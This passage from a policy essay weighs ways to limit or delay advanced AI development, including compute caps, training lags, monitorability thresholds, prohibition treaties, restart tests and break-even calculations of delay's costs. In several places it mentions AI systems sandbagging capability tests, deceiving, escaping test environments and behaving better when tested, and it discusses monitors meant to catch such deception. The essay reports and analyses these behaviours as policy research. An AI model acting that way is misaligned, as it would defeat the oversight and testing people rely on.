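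A looser version is a cap on research computing. Companies might have to use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Outside auditors would check the shares. To avoid arguments over what counts as safety research, companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that used that share to improve its models would then also be helping its rivals. The same publication rule would be a good way to police Anthropic's exemption for safety work, though some security research would have to stay secret.

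A fixed cap would gradually become less effective, because better methods let researchers do more with the same computing power. Lifland and colleagues therefore want the government to measure capabilities and adjust the shares. Any decision to loosen the cap would then depend on those measurements, so they would have to be accurate. A company that knew the tests could distort the results by making its models underperform on purpose.

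Another option is to let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. In November, Westover suggested a six-month lag as a stop-gap. His alternative would ban AI research with any model made after January 2026. Under a six-month lag, a model finished in June becomes available in December, so AI's help with research keeps improving after a delay. With a fixed cut-off date, that help stays at the January 2026 level until the government changes the rule. Westover also suggests limiting spending on research computing to zero, or to 10 percent of its level at the end of 2026.

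A lag is easy to understand and fairly easy to audit because it depends on a date, not on anyone's opinion of the model. A developer can't avoid the wait by claiming that its safeguards are excellent. But a dangerous model will still be dangerous after nine months unless someone has found and fixed the problem, and a harmless model has to wait just as long.

The last option is a limit on risk itself. Lifland and colleagues give the example of requiring each company to keep its existential risk below 1 percent a month. They consider this the ideal kind of rule if governments could carry it out well. But if the risk is independent from month to month, 1 percent a month adds up to about 11 percent over a year and 45 percent over five years. Few people would accept the limit if it were stated as an annual figure. Assessors also can't reliably tell a monthly risk of 1 percent from one of 0.1 percent,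 so a company seeking approval and an official hostile to it could each find an assessor who supports the verdict they want.

Westover doubts such risk assessments and wants limits now, while researchers develop better assessments. He argues that a company proves it is serious by slowing down at once, whereas a promise to stop when things become dangerous is hard to believe. This is a good argument for starting early, but it doesn't settle when the limits should end. Limits meant as a stopgap could last a very long time if they stay in place until there is a mature science of risk assessment.

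### "Evolving limits"

On November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people should rise as safety techniques improve and people's own abilities grow. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system could be beyond human control if people couldn't understand it.

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that leading developers might agree to cap the yearly growth in AI capability. Under such a cap, AI would eventually reach any given level of capability, whether or not anyone had learned to control it. The 2026 version is stricter in principle because developers would have to wait at each threshold until they had adequate safeguards.

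Whether it would be stricter in practice depends on details that OpenAI has not supplied. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the essay doesn't say where the first limit would be or what would happen to a company that broke the agreement. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman called it a "high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot.

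The thresholds would depend partly on perplexity, which a developer calculates from the probability p that a model gave to each token that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 in 8 would have a perplexity of 8. Lower scores are better.

Perplexity would have made a poor limit on AI development in recent years. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's published perplexity scores show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. Most of the progress came from post-training and step-by-step reasoning. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to build models with perplexity much lower than GPT-4's, they could still have built nearly everything they released up to late 2025.

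The scale is also uneven. Some text is unpredictable, so no model can reach a perplexity of 1, and nobody knows what the lowest possible score is. If it is 5, a fall from 8 to 7.8 would close only 7 percent of the remaining gap, but a fall from 5.4 to 5.2 would close half of it. Pachocki, who proposed the measure, expects small gains near the minimum to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence, according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*. A limit would therefore have to get much finer just as mistakes became more dangerous. OpenAI would need to combine perplexity with other tests, which it wants to do.

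For the first threshold, Altman and Brockman would make monitorability the main condition, meaning that people can still follow what a model is doing and detect misbehaviour. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that Pachocki gives the example of a successor to today's monitors of models' written reasoning. Companies could declare the condition met within weeks if any new monitor would do, but they might never meet it if the monitor had to catch every deception by a model more intelligent than its makers. A usable version would specify what share of planted deceptions the monitor must catch and how capable the model attempting them must be.

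### Prohibition

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. Governments would not lift the ban before there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

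Requiring scientific consensus prevents a company from ending the prohibition by approving its own work. But scientists disagree sharply about AI, and they may never reach consensus about a machine that nobody has built. The statement also doesn't specify which experts count or how many must agree. If 70 percent of experts thought superintelligence was safe, some signatories would presumably call that a consensus, while others would point to the 30 percent predicting disaster.

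Public support could be easier to obtain and less informative, because a popular product or an expensive advertising campaign might change people's minds without making anything safer. A poll, a referendum and a legislative vote could also give different answers. Requiring public support still has a point, even though such support isn't evidence of safety, because no technical test can establish whether people consent to a risk that others want to impose on them.

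The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, published a much more detailed draft treaty in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of what outside estimates say GPT-4 used, and require supervision of those above 10²². It would also restrict research into more efficient training, since otherwise developers could build ever more capable models within the limit. People could keep using existing AI systems.

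The draft's limits are far stricter than a ban on superintelligence alone, because they stop developers well short of the danger. MIRI wants a wide margin because, it argues, nobody knows which training run would produce a superintelligent system. The limits are clear enough for a developer to know whether it may start a run. The condition for lifting them is less clear, because the countries involved would have to agree that development could proceed without the risk of catastrophe.

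Any prohibition also makes it harder to gather the evidence that would justify ending it. Amodei argues that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from models that weak. The same could be true of today's models if the flaws of superintelligent models appear only at higher levels of ability. In that case, researchers under a prohibition could wait for decades without learning whether it was safe to continue.

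Supporters of a prohibition can reply that today's models already deceive, conspire and break out of test environments, that nobody can yet reliably prevent this, and that researchers still have years of useful experiments to do. That seems right, and it suggests that before governments begin to relax the prohibition, developers should be able to prevent the failures they have already seen. Governments could then allow a slightly more capable model under strict isolation, much as drug regulators allow small trials before large ones. But each stage would carry some of the risk that the prohibition was meant to avoid.

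### Conditions that a company can pass or fail

A restart test can become too easy if a company may take it repeatedly. Suppose a company could resume training after any week in which testers failed to break out of its systems, and an insecure system had a 20 percent chance of passing each week by luck. If the company made only superficial repairs between attempts, it would have a 67 percent chance of passing within five weeks. If it had to pass three weeks in a row, its chance of doing so in any given three weeks would be less than 1 percent.

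Requiring testers to find no weaknesses at all would keep the company closed forever if they searched long enough, because large computer systems always contain some, as OpenAI's agents demonstrated in September. The condition should instead fix the amount of searching in advance. For example, agents at least as capable as the new model might make 1,000 attempts to escape, and the company could resume if every successful escape set off an alarm within five minutes. Any major repair would restart the count. An embedded evaluator or a regulator would run the test and publish both the failures and the passes.

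The rule also has to say what happens if nobody completes the test. A government could let a halt lapse after 90 days unless the regulator published reasons for renewing it. That would stop officials from making a temporary halt permanent through neglect, but an understaffed regulator could then let a dangerous project restart by missing a deadline. Where the feared harm is extinction, it makes more sense to continue the halt until the company passes, and to let a court order a slow regulator to run the test.

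## What caution costs, and when delay is worth it

Halting development until a company passes a safety test is the cautious choice only if the halt itself does little harm. If the company's next model would have helped to cure a cancer, the harm includes the deaths from that cancer in the meantime. Economists use the term "opportunity cost" for the benefit people give up when they choose something else. Delaying AI could mean losing lives, knowledge and economic growth, and these losses are easy to overlook because nobody can name the patients a missing drug would have saved.

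### The case against delay

Econlib (2007), an economics website, argues that the unseen losses from preventing progress are as real as the visible damage from allowing it. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* makes nearly the opposite claim, that the costs of prevention are usually tangible and immediate, while the costs of doing nothing are vaguer and come later. Each is right about some costs. A company that has to postpone a model can estimate its lost sales and complain to legislators, but people who would have lived longer with a better drug don't know who they are, so they can't complain.

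The philosopher Max More proposed a rival to the precautionary principle in *The Proactionary Principle* (2005). It came out of a 2004 meeting of the Extropy Institute, which he had co-founded to promote the use of technology to improve human life. Under his principle, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict a technology, and they must also count the opportunities that a restriction would destroy. Natural dangers such as disease are treated on the same basis as dangers from technology. More claims that if people had applied precaution widely in the past, the world would have no chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays.

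More's principle still allows restrictions in proportion to a threat that is both severe and reasonably probable. It lets people discount a harm they could adapt to, which might cover lost jobs but not extinction. A follower of More who thought extinction from AI was likely could therefore favour strict limits. The main practical difference is who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Under More's principle, whoever wants to stop the company loses, even though the company holds most of the evidence. Holbrook and Briggle (2013), in *Knowing and acting*, observe that how much knowledge people demand before acting tends to depend on their position. Companies that burn fossil fuels, for example, gain from going ahead early and don't bear all the costs of the pollution.

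ITIF's *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) makes a similar case about AI. ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, prefers an "innovation principle", under which governments encourage new technology and regulate specific harms where markets and existing laws can't manage them. Some of its examples are persuasive. New York made companies pay for police escorts during self-driving car tests, and very little testing took place there. ITIF also cites an estimate that a ban on self-driving cars would deprive the United States of $900 billion a year in savings from fewer crashes.

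Most of ITIF's examples concern uses such as delivery robots and facial recognition, where mistakes would be limited and correctable. The think tank accepts precaution for nuclear power because mistakes there could be catastrophic, so its argument depends on AI not carrying a similar risk. To support this, it quoted a computing executive who compared the chance of a scientist building a murderous AI with that of someone accidentally building a space station out of Lego. That was easier to believe in 2019 than after the escapes of 2026. ITIF's advice to wait for a problem and then craft a remedy still suits most uses of AI, but it wouldn't work if the problem killed everyone.

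Going without advanced AI could also be dangerous, since it might have prevented a war or stopped an engineered plague. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed this continuing danger against the one-off risk of launching a superintelligent system. In this model, waiting makes sense as long as the chance of a safe launch is rising proportionally faster than humanity's chance of surviving the other dangers is falling.

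Suppose, with invented numbers, that other dangers carry a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year and that AI would remove them completely. A year's delay is then worthwhile only if it lowers AI's own extinction risk by at least about 0.1 percentage points. If it would lower that risk from 10 percent to 9, waiting is much safer. Binder was still surprised by how easily a launch risk of a few percent turned out to be a rational gamble. The argument also depends on AI reducing the other dangers, but it might increase some of them first, for example by helping people make biological weapons.

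### A break-even calculation

About 60 million people die each year, out of some 8 billion. Suppose that a new AI system would prevent all of those deaths, so a year's delay would cost 60 million lives. If existing lives count equally, the delay saves more lives than it costs when it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than:

60 million / 8 billion = 0.75 percentage points

If AI would prevent only a share s of deaths, the threshold falls to 0.75 × s. The table gives the expected number of lives, in millions, gained or lost by a one-year delay.

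| Share of deaths AI would prevent | Break-even cut in risk (percentage points) | If delay cuts risk by 0.01 points | If delay cuts risk by 0.1 points | If delay cuts risk by 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.75 | −59 | −52 | +20 |
| 50% | 0.375 | −29 | −22 | +50 |
| 10% | 0.075 | −5 | +2 | +74 |
| 1% | 0.0075 | +0.2 | +7 | +79 |

Preventing every death would mean ending ageing, accidents and violence, so the top row makes a very optimistic assumption about AI. Many people also die of treatable diseases because they can't get treatment, and a more intelligent model wouldn't necessarily change that.

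If launching AI a year later pushed back every later cure by a year, the eventual loss would be a full year's worth of the deaths that AI could prevent, even if the cures rolled out slowly. A slow rollout would only make the full loss take longer to appear. Delay would cause fewer deaths if clinical trials or hospital budgets were the main constraint on cures, because a year's delay to the model might then delay the cures by only a few months.

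The other unknown is how much risk a delay removes. Someone who puts the total risk of extinction from AI at 0.1 percent can't expect any delay to reduce it by 0.75 percentage points. Someone who puts it at 20 percent would get that reduction if a year of safety work removed just under 4 percent of the risk. People who disagree about delay often agree on the arithmetic but disagree about how dangerous AI is, or how quickly safety research reduces the danger.

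The calculation slightly overstates the deaths caused by waiting, because some of the people who would die during the delay would also have died if the company had launched and the model had killed everyone. If the risk of that is 20 percent, the break-even figure falls from 0.75 to about 0.6 percentage points. The calculation also holds only if the delay postpones the system, rather than just changing which company builds it.

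Shorter delays can be justified by much smaller reductions in risk. On the most generous assumption about AI's benefits, a waiting period that sets development back by 15 days would lead to at most about 2.5 million additional deaths, so it would have to cut the risk by about 0.03 percentage points. That is still a demanding standard for anyone who thinks the danger is remote.

### Counting life-years or future generations

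Most people who die in any year are old, so the result changes if we count years of life instead of lives. Suppose AI would give each person it saved 10 more years on average, while the average person alive has 40 years left. The break-even reduction would then fall to a quarter of 0.75 percentage points, or about 0.19. But if AI cured ageing, an 80-year-old and a child would both have very long lives left, and the figure would return to roughly 0.75.

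Counting future generations makes a much bigger difference. If the 10¹⁶ people who might one day live on Earth count as much as those alive now, reducing extinction risk by one in 160 million is worth more than saving 60 million lives. Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that, on this view, even very long delays to technology could be worthwhile if they made humanity's survival more likely.

Counting future people doesn't always make the case for delay stronger, though. If a delay made extinction even slightly more likely, perhaps by leaving humanity exposed to other dangers, the same calculation would count just as heavily against it. It would also be hard to defend letting 60 million people die for a one in 160 million reduction in risk that nobody could measure.

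### Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence

More than two decades later, Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asked what would be best for people already alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette. People have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, which would mean living about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, an immediate launch raises life expectancy when:

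(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97 percent

The 97 percent limit depends on the 1,400-year assumption and on the only choice being to launch now or never. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent. If waiting could make the launch safer, a 97 percent risk would be a very good reason to wait.

Bostrom's next model does allow waiting. Let p₀ be the risk of launching today, and suppose that safety work reduces this risk at a steady rate r. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one. The delay that gives existing people the longest expected lives is:

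delay in years = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the result is negative, it is best to launch at once. With Bostrom's death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, the formula gives these delays in years:

| Risk if launched today | Safety work removes 1% of the risk each year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
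| 80% | 14.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

When safety work progresses very quickly, a short delay brings most of the benefit of waiting. When it progresses very slowly, waiting adds little safety, so launching at once is better unless the initial risk is very high. Bostrom concludes that the best delay is usually modest, often a few years or less.

The short delays depend partly on a questionable simplification. Bostrom's model assumes that 1 in 40 people, or 2.5 percent, die each year before launch. But he also writes that 170,000 people die each day, which is about 0.8 percent of the population a year. The average person has 40 years left, but the model spreads deaths evenly over time when most come late in life. Its death rate for the first years of waiting is therefore about three times too high.

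With a death rate of 0.75 percent, the best delay for a 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year rises from eight months to about 11 years. The right delay is somewhat shorter, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but it is still years. So even someone who cares only about existing people may have reason to wait much longer than the delays in Bostrom's table.

Bostrom's later models account for people who prefer benefits sooner, the better quality of life that AI might bring, and changes in the pace of safety work. He expects safety work to be fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence, because researchers can then study the system itself. He therefore suggests being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until that point and then pausing, usually for months or a few years.

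For this plan to work, companies that have raced towards superintelligence must recognise that they have nearly reached it and then stop. An overconfident company could easily conclude after the first quick safety gains that the work is finished. Much of the danger might also come earlier, during internal deployment, when there is no launch to postpone.

Bostrom also lists ways a pause could go wrong. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Badly designed rules could produce paperwork instead of safety, and a temporary pause could turn into a permanent ban. He says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy. In a preface to the online version, he adds that finding the best date overall would mean considering other important factors, which he leaves out.

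Critics doubt that readers will remember these qualifications. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* expected people to quote it as vague support for going faster. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads it as a case for acceleration, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom's surgery comparison leaves out important differences. A patient's death in surgery doesn't prevent all future generations from existing, and most surgeons operate only on people who have consented.

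### The value of keeping an option open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that waiting can be valuable even when going ahead looks worthwhile. A government that leaves a valley wild this year can still dam it next year, but once it has flooded the valley, it can't restore the original. If it may soon learn more about what the valley is worth, it should count the loss of that choice against building now. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open the option value of waiting.

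In this invented example, a new model has a 90 percent chance of being safe. Releasing it now is worth 100 if it is safe and −500 if it is dangerous, and the harm is irreversible. Waiting a year reduces the benefit of a safe model to 95. We also assume that any test mentioned below never raises a false alarm.

| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Never release the model | 0 |
| Release it now | 40 |
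| Wait a year and learn nothing | 35.5 |
| Wait a year for a test that catches half of dangerous models | 60.5 |
| Wait a year for a test that catches every dangerous model | 85.5 |

Releasing the model now is better than never releasing it, but waiting for a decent test is better still. A test that caught only one dangerous model in ten would just about justify the delay. Waiting is a mistake if the company would learn nothing from it, or would release the model whatever the test showed.

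Waiting would also be a mistake here if the harm were easy to undo. Suppose the company could withdraw the model if it proved dangerous, limiting the harm to −20. Releasing the model at once would then be worth 88, more than waiting for a perfect test. The case for waiting is therefore stronger for a model that people can download and keep than for one the company can switch off, provided switching it off would end the harm.

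Deaths during a delay are irreversible too, so any estimate of what is lost by waiting has to include them. But the survivors of a one-year delay can still decide to launch, an option that extinction would permanently remove. If officials turned the delay into a permanent ban, they would destroy most of the option value that had justified the delay.

One of Bostrom's models includes safety tests for a system whose initial risk is unknown and could be anything from 1 to 99 percent. Testers run a new test each time safety work has removed another 20 percent of the remaining risk, and the chance that the system fails each test equals its current risk. The best plan in this model is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to hold it back if it keeps failing. Such tests usually can't distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk, but they can expose a very dangerous system. The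 model doesn't account for a system that recognises the tests and behaves better during them.

### What the economic models assume

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman modeled a technology that raises productivity but may cause a disaster. Society gradually learns whether the disaster is coming, and an industry that has adopted the technology may be unable to switch back. They found that it is best to adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up as people become more confident that it is safe. If the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, faster improvement can be a reason to adopt it more slowly.

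Their result depends on people learning about the danger as time passes, whether or not they use the technology. The economist Joshua Gans changed this assumption in a 2025 paper. He found that if people learn about harms mainly by using AI, faster adoption is generally better, especially if they can reverse course, because problems show up sooner. The truth is probably between these two results. Researchers learned a great deal from the Hugging Face attack that they hadn't predicted, which supports Gans, but nobody could learn from a failure that killed everyone.

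Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much extinction risk people should accept for faster growth. In his simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a fixed chance δ of extinction. It makes sense to continue as long as:

δ × v < 10 percent

Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. If the yearly risk is 1 percent, the left-hand side is 6 percent and people should use the AI. If the yearly risk is 2 percent, the left-hand side is 12 percent and they should stop at once.

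As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters relatively more. Eventually v gets high enough that they should stop even at the lower risk. When that happens depends on γ, a number describing how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With a yearly risk of 1 percent, Jones gets these results:

| γ | Years of using the AI | Final consumption, compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
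|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

Jones says that his risk figures are "completely made up", but the results show how much a small error could matter. Suppose γ is 1 and a company believes the yearly risk is 1 percent when it is really 2 percent. The company would run the AI for 40 years, expecting a 33 percent chance of extinction when the actual chance was 55 percent. With a yearly risk of 2 percent, it should not have run the AI at all.

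Growth alone isn't a good reason to take large risks unless extra money keeps its value unusually well. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) explains that when γ, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value, is 2, well-being can't exceed 7 on a scale where the average American today is at 6. Even infinite wealth would then justify at most a 1 in 7 chance of extinction. Longer lives are a much better reason, because people would be trading one risk of death against another. In an article by Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, Jones says that if AI halved death rates, the acceptable risk of extinction could rise from 4 percent to 25 percent or more.

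In Jones's simple model, waiting doesn't make AI any safer, so the model can't show whether delay is worthwhile. It also implies that poor people should accept more risk than rich people, because higher consumption would benefit them more. Bostrom makes a similar point about people who are old or ill. A single policy on delay will therefore suit some people much better than others, and those with the most to gain from speed have little say in the policy.

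The companies in these models also know things that regulators don't. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) point out that private laboratories often disagree with regulators about how far to develop a technology and so have little incentive to report their beliefs honestly. In their analysis, a fixed tax on risky research combined with a hard limit on experiments performs best under the worst assumptions about what a laboratory might learn.

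### Deaths after Japan's nuclear shutdown

After the Fukushima Daiichi accident in March 2011, Japan shut down all its nuclear power stations within 14 months and burned imported fossil fuels instead. Electricity prices rose by as much as 38 percent in some regions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Shutdown of nuclear after Fukushima caused more deaths than the accident itself* (2019). In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) treated the price rise as a natural experiment and found that it reduced energy use and increased deaths during very cold weather.

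In a summary for the Cato Institute (2020), Neidell and colleagues compared these deaths with the accident's toll, citing an estimated 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. If their estimates held for the whole country, higher electricity prices would probably have killed more people within four years than the evacuation and radiation combined.

This is good evidence that a precaution can kill people nobody was thinking about. The evacuation was also a precaution, so very few of the deaths in either group came from radiation. But radiation might have killed more people without the evacuation, and the comparison leaves out any later accident that the shutdown prevented. The abstract of the revised paper, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, still reports the deaths in cold weather but omits the earlier claim that they outnumber those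 from the accident.

### Delays in drug approval

In 1962 Congress required drug companies to prove that their products worked, which also slowed the arrival of new medicines. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs introduced each year had fallen by more than half, and concluded that patients had lost more than they gained from the law. His critics replied that the decline had begun before the law and had also happened in other countries.

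Better evidence comes from a 1992 law that let the FDA charge drug companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that the resulting faster approvals saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper limit for the harm from drugs approved in this period and later withdrawn as unsafe was 56,000 years of life lost. Even on the least favourable of these figures, faster approval did more good than harm.

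After 1992, drug companies still had to submit evidence of safety and effectiveness, but the FDA had more people to read it. This suggests that when an AI model has to wait because a regulator has only a few qualified testers, hiring more would shorten the delay without accepting weaker evidence of safety.

### How common are false alarms?

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner looked for cases where governments had regulated a danger that turned out not to exist. They collected 88 alleged examples, many from authors who accuse regulators of overreacting. They counted a case as a false alarm only if governments had actually regulated the suspected risk and later science showed with at least "high confidence" that it wasn't real.

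Only four of the 88 cases qualified: the American response to swine flu in 1976, and restrictions prompted by saccharin, food irradiation and southern leaf corn blight, a maize disease. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real dangers, such as acid rain. In another third, the science was still unsettled. The rest included alarms that had never led to regulation and cases where reducing one risk had increased another.

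Hansen and Tickner's count doesn't fully support their conclusion that fear of false alarms is misplaced. The unsettled cases may include unnecessary rules that nobody has yet shown to be unnecessary. For instance, they put mobile phones in this group, and a 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found that phones probably don't cause brain cancer. Their count of false alarms also leaves out two kinds of case that opponents of precaution complain about. Their definition excludes rules that reduced a real but tiny risk at enormous cost, and they put precautions that created a new danger in a separate category.

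The 88 cases don't show how often regulators make mistakes, either, because they aren't a random sample of regulations. The European Environment Agency's first collection of ignored warnings can't show how often warnings prove wrong, because its editors chose cases in which the warnings had proved right. The collection does show that waiting for proof can do great harm, as with asbestos, for which the agency dates the first clear warning to 1898.

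### How far these cases carry over to AI

Delaying AI could cause harms like those in these cases. Patients could wait longer for treatments, prices could be higher than necessary, and the victims could be hard to identify. But powerful AI might kill everyone, which a bad drug or a damaged reactor can't do, so the possible benefits of delay have no good historical parallel.

Japan's nuclear shutdown may lead us to overestimate the harm of halting AI development. Japan gave up electricity that people were already using to heat their homes, while a halt on building more capable models would leave everyone with the models they have. A closer parallel would be a rule that kept existing reactors running but delayed an untested new design.

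Japan's shutdown of its nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident supports the worry that temporary measures can outlast their original purpose. More than a decade later, most of those reactors had not restarted, partly because of new safety requirements and local opposition. Some of that caution may have been wise. Still, anyone who justifies a pause in AI development by the limited harm of a six-month delay should also consider the harm of a ten-year delay.

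### Delay without safety work

How much a delay reduces the danger depends on the safety work done during it. Suppose launching a system today carries a 20 percent risk of extinction. If a year of safety work removed a tenth of that risk, or 2 percentage points, it would save 160 million lives in expectation, far more than the 60 million that could be lost because of the delay. If the work removed only a hundredth of the risk, it would save 16 million, and the delay would be worthwhile only if AI could prevent less than about 27 percent of those 60 million deaths. If nobody did anything useful with the year, the delay would only lead to more deaths.

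A pause can be of some use even if alignment research stalls. Governments can pass laws and build up testing agencies, and software companies can use existing models to find and fix weaknesses in power grids and hospitals. Researchers can also watch current models for longer and may discover abilities or failures they had missed. But chips and training methods may keep improving during a pause. Bostrom warns that capability could then jump suddenly when the pause ended, leaving developers less time to learn from the models in between.

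A company that wants to resume development may overrate its safety work, and officials who ordered the halt may not want to admit that it has accomplished little. Outsiders could check progress every few months, using a measure both sides agreed on at the start.

If the measurements barely improve, people could reasonably draw opposite conclusions. Under Bostrom's formula, very slow progress on a 20 percent risk is a reason to launch at once, because existing people would die during the wait without the launch becoming much safer. Someone who also cares about future generations would conclude from the same slow progress that developers don't yet know how to make the system safe, and that a 20 percent chance of losing everyone who might ever live is far too high to justify ending the wait.

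## Whether the rules can work when rivals do not follow them

If one developer delays a dangerous system while a rival builds the same thing on the original schedule, the delay achieves nothing, and the rival's system may be the more dangerous one. Governments and companies often give this as their reason for not slowing down. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. If one side slows down, its rivals will continue.
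2. The rivals are less careful.
3. Therefore one side's restraint makes a catastrophe more likely.

Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, has asserted both premises. NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'* quotes him as saying in September 2026, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause". According to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*, he also told a congressional committee that it matters "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this".

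Amodei wants to slow AI development but accepts part of the argument. In November, he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also thinks a careful company can make the overall risk lower than if the company didn't exist.

The conclusion follows from the two premises only if the careful side gains too little safety from the extra time to make up for losing ground.

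### What China would do

China's current conduct supports Bessent's view. In July, after more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help pace the industry, Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) found no sign that Beijing wanted to slow down. In December, senior Chinese AI figures rejected the idea at a forum in Hong Kong. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* quotes Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, as saying "Development is paramount".

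But there is much less evidence about the first premise, which concerns how China would respond if the United States slowed down. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports the Chinese government's hostile reply to Amodei's September essay. The essay also urged Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, so the reply is weak evidence of how China would answer an offer that bound both countries equally.

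Some influential Chinese scientists do favour limits. Gao would restrict systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Andrew Yao, one of the leaders of China's AI safety institute, warning that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". MIRI wants a treaty, so it has an interest in collecting encouraging quotations. These scientists also don't decide what China does.

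The belief that a rival won't pause can also be self-fulfilling. As evidence that America won't pause, a Chinese official could quote Bessent, or Trump, who said in November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. If each government cites the other's refusal as the reason for its own, nobody learns what either would do if the other stopped.

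### When one side's restraint lowers the total risk

Suppose, with invented numbers, that developer A would build a system with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and developer B one with a 20 percent risk. Only the first system matters, because whoever has it can stop the other. If neither slows down, A has an 80 percent chance of being first, so the total risk is:

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12%

The table shows how this changes if A slows down or a rule binds both developers.

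| What happens | A's chance of being first | A's risk | B's risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither slows down | 80% | 10% | 20% | 12% |
| A slows down but gets no safer | 40% | 10% | 20% | 16% |
| A stops for good | 0% | – | 20% | 20% |
| A halves its risk but loses part of its lead | 60% | 5% | 20% | 11% |
| A halves its risk, and B slows down too because it copies A | 80% | 5% | 20% | 8% |
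| A rule makes both halve their risk | 80% | 5% | 10% | 6% |

The race argument holds if A wastes its pause or never ends it. But if A halves its risk, slowing down lowers the total risk as long as A's chance of being first stays above 53 percent. A binding rule lowers the total risk more than anything A can do alone.

The assumption that only the first system matters fits a race to superintelligence but not biological misuse, where either developer's model could help a terrorist. If both systems can independently cause a catastrophe, the total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28 percent. If A stops, the total falls to 20 percent, even though the less careful B continues.

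Amodei could answer that carefully built AI will be one of the best defences against carelessly built AI. If A's system halved the risk from B's, the total risk with both would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 percent. It would then be very slightly safer for A to go ahead than to stop, so the argument depends on how good the defence is.

### A model of the race

In that example, each developer's level of care is fixed unless the developer slows down or a rule changes it. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, developers choose their own level of care. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. That team's system succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

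Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

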